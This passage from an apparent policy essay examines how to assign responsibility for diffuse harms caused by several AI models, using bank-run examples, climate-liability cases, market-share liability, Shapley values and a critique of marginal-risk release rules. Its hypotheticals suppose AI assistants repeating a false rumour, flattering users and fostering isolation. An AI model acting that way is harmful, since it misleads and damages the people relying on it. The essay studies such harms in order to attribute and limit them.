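That correction doesn't help when causes work together. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* explains that smoking, inactivity and poor diet may together cause a heart attack, which then counts towards all three, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Likewise, someone might become isolated only because an AI companion and a social media feed both encouraged it.

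### Three models, each sufficient alone

Suppose a bank fails if 10% of its depositors withdraw their money on the same day. Three companies' assistants repeat a false rumour that the bank is in trouble, and each prompts a different 12% of depositors to withdraw that day. If any one assistant had not repeated the rumour, 24% would still have withdrawn and the bank would still have failed. Each assistant's attributable fraction is therefore zero, although together they caused the whole failure.

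Such a harm is overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. In other cases, every cause is necessary. If each of the three assistants prompted only 4% of depositors to withdraw, the bank would fail at 12% but survive at 8%, so removing any one assistant would save it. Each assistant would then have an attributable fraction of 100%, and the three fractions would add up to 300%.

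*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes a way to divide up cases so that the shares always total 100%. But the method has to assume "no redundancy", which rules out cases like the first bank failure, and the paper states that all its assumptions are hard to check.

Overdetermination matters more for outcomes with a threshold, such as an election, a bank run or a newspaper going bankrupt, than for loneliness, which mostly adds up person by person.

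### What climate science can do that AI research can't

Courts often ask whether the plaintiff would have been injured but for the defendant's actions. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, apply this but-for test to fossil fuel companies. They simulate the climate with all emissions, then without one company's emissions. They use the difference in global temperature to estimate how much hotter the five hottest days of the year became in each region, and how much income people lost as a result. They attribute about $1.98 trillion of losses between 1991 and 2020 to Chevron, with a 90% range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion.

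The amount of harm attributed to one model depends partly on choices that science can't settle, such as when to start counting. A company responsible for 5% of emissions caused $4.2 trillion of losses if the count starts in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus on climate change. Similarly, if a chatbot had flattered its users for a year before anyone showed that flattery was harmful, a court would have to decide whether to count the harm from that year.

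Climate change also provides a real case close to overdetermination. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 213 heatwaves and 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. Even the smallest producer, Elgaugol, emitted enough to make 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely than in the preindustrial climate. Yet removing Elgaugol's emissions from today's climate would presumably change very little, because the other producers' emissions would remain. The apparent size of its contribution therefore depends on whether one adds it to the preindustrial climate or subtracts it from today's. Scientific American cautions that many estimates for individual companies are very uncertain, partly because the most extreme heatwaves are rare.

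Even with this evidence, only a small fraction of climate lawsuits had succeeded by May 2025, and none of those had led to liability damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025).

AI researchers would have much less to build on. Callahan and Mankin used a public database of each company's emissions, but AI researchers have no comparable public record of who talked to which model about what. Callahan and Mankin also used climate models that scientists have tested for decades, whereas simulated populations still fail basic checks. And a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, while an hour with one chatbot may do far more harm than an hour with another.

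The but-for test also requires assuming what everyone else would have done. Callahan and Mankin hold the rest of the oil trade constant, although other companies might have sold some of the oil if Chevron hadn't. In the loneliness example, 60 of the 1,000 adults use the model with 30% of the users. If that model disappeared and 50 of them moved to an equally harmful rival, removing it would prevent 0.3 cases instead of 1.8. The 1.8 figure is the better basis for compensation, since the company shouldn't escape paying because a rival would have done the same damage, but 0.3 is a better guide to what withholding the model would achieve.

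### Splitting the bill

Some courts have relaxed the but-for test when it would leave victims with nobody to sue. Judith Sindell developed cancer because her mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. Many companies had made DES, and she couldn't tell which had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California ruled 4–3 that manufacturers could be liable in proportion to their share of the market. A company with 30% of the market would pay $300,000 of $1 million in damages.

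Market-share liability would need less evidence about AI than the but-for test, but someone would have to define the market. A company might have 30% of all chatbot conversations but only 10% of those in which people seek companionship, and it would be unfair to base its liability for loneliness on conversations about coding. The rule made sense for DES because the companies sold the same drug, but chatbots differ, and a developer that had made its model less flattering would pay as much per user as one that hadn't. Callahan and Mankin note that some jurisdictions have limited market-share liability and that courts may be reluctant to use it in place of the but-for test.

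Another approach is to average each contributor's effect over all combinations of the others. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, do this for the causes of stroke. They remove the causes one at a time, record how much each removal reduces the disease, and average each cause's results over different orders of removal. Game theorists call this average a Shapley value. The averages always add up to the joint effect, so the three assistants that each prompted 12% of depositors to withdraw would each get a third of the blame.

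The methods can give very different results when the contributors are unequal. Suppose the bank still fails when 10% of depositors withdraw, but assistant A prompts 8% to withdraw, B prompts 6% and C prompts 3%.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| Share of withdrawals | 47% | 35% | 18% |
| Shapley value | 67% | 17% | 17% |

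The but-for test singles out model A because it is the only model whose removal alone would have saved the bank. If the models are added one at a time, B triggers the bank's failure in only one of the six possible orders, and so does C. They therefore get equal Shapley values, even though B prompted twice as many withdrawals as C.

Shapley values take a lot of computation. Ten models could be removed in over 3.6 million orders, although Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell suggest that a random sample of 1,000 or more is enough. It is harder to estimate how much harm would have occurred without each combination of models, which no experiment on a whole society can show. The causes also affect each other. Diet affects blood pressure in the stroke study, and one company's model might similarly learn a false claim from text that another company's model wrote. Li and colleagues add that harm to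 a user can depend on the order of interactions. If someone spends months with a flattering assistant and then switches to another that confirms the same suspicions, the second may do more damage than it would have alone.

All these methods would work better with provenance marks, which are hidden patterns or signed records that identify the model behind a text or image. If the first article to spread the bank rumour carried one, investigators would know which model wrote it. But people can remove many marks by editing, anyone running an open model can leave them out, and a mark doesn't show how many readers acted on the article.

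For private conversations, investigators would need usage logs. A company wouldn't have to hand these over, because an independent auditor could instead ask it how many users in the country heard the rumour from its assistant that week, and which version they were using. With that number and a survey of depositors, the auditor could estimate how many withdrawals each assistant prompted. The answer would also help a company describe the chain of events, which an incident report under the EU's Code should include.

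### "It's already out there"

Developers face a version of the but-for test whenever they decide whether to release a model. Under Google's framework, if a model reaches a misuse threshold, including the one for manipulation, the company considers what other developers have already made public. If other models "are similarly capable and have few mitigations", the risk added by Google's release is probably low. Google also considers how well its own safeguards work and how widely it will release the model, among other factors. The framework doesn't list other developers' models as a consideration when Google decides whether to release models that greatly accelerate AI research.

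The threshold, by contrast, uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Google could therefore conclude that a model was manipulative enough to cause severe harm and still release it because a rival's model was just as manipulative.

This reasoning is persuasive for a single decision. Withholding a useful model deprives people of its benefits, and may prevent almost no harm if they can get the same capability elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) also counts existing defences when it assesses marginal risk. For example, email filters can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. Google similarly says that some safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them.

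The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that small increases in risk can accumulate unnoticed when every developer judges its model only by the risk it adds. If each new model increases some harm by 4%, and every developer accepts any increase below 5%, the harm will grow by 48% after ten releases without anyone breaking their own rule. The report suggests setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before comparing marginal risks. If the limit were 20% above the original level, the fifth release would exceed it.

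Google's clause partly guards against this because it refers to models that are already public, so the first developer to release a dangerous model can't use it. But once one careless developer has released such a model, the clause gives the others a reason to follow, and the weakest safeguards in the industry can become the standard. If the careless developer later improves its safeguards, the others lose their excuse, but they may not reassess models they have already released.

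Marginal reasoning is also less convincing for diffuse harms than for weapons. A would-be attacker needs only one capable model, so a second one may add little risk. But a second companion app can make its own users lonelier, however many people the first one has affected. It adds little harm only if most of its users would otherwise have used something equally harmful. A company that puts its model into a popular search engine or phone will reach many people who would not have looked for a rival's chatbot. It should have to estimate the number of these people before claiming that its marginal risk is low.

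Defenders of marginal reasoning can reply that a single company can't control the total harm, and that if it held back alone, its users would mostly move to less careful competitors. That may well be true, but it supports a limit that binds every developer better than it supports letting each one measure itself against the others. A strict limit could keep out a safer AI companion that would draw people away from a worse one, so it would need an exception. A regulator could allow such a release if the developer expected it to reduce the total harm, then check the usage logs after six months to see where its users had come from.
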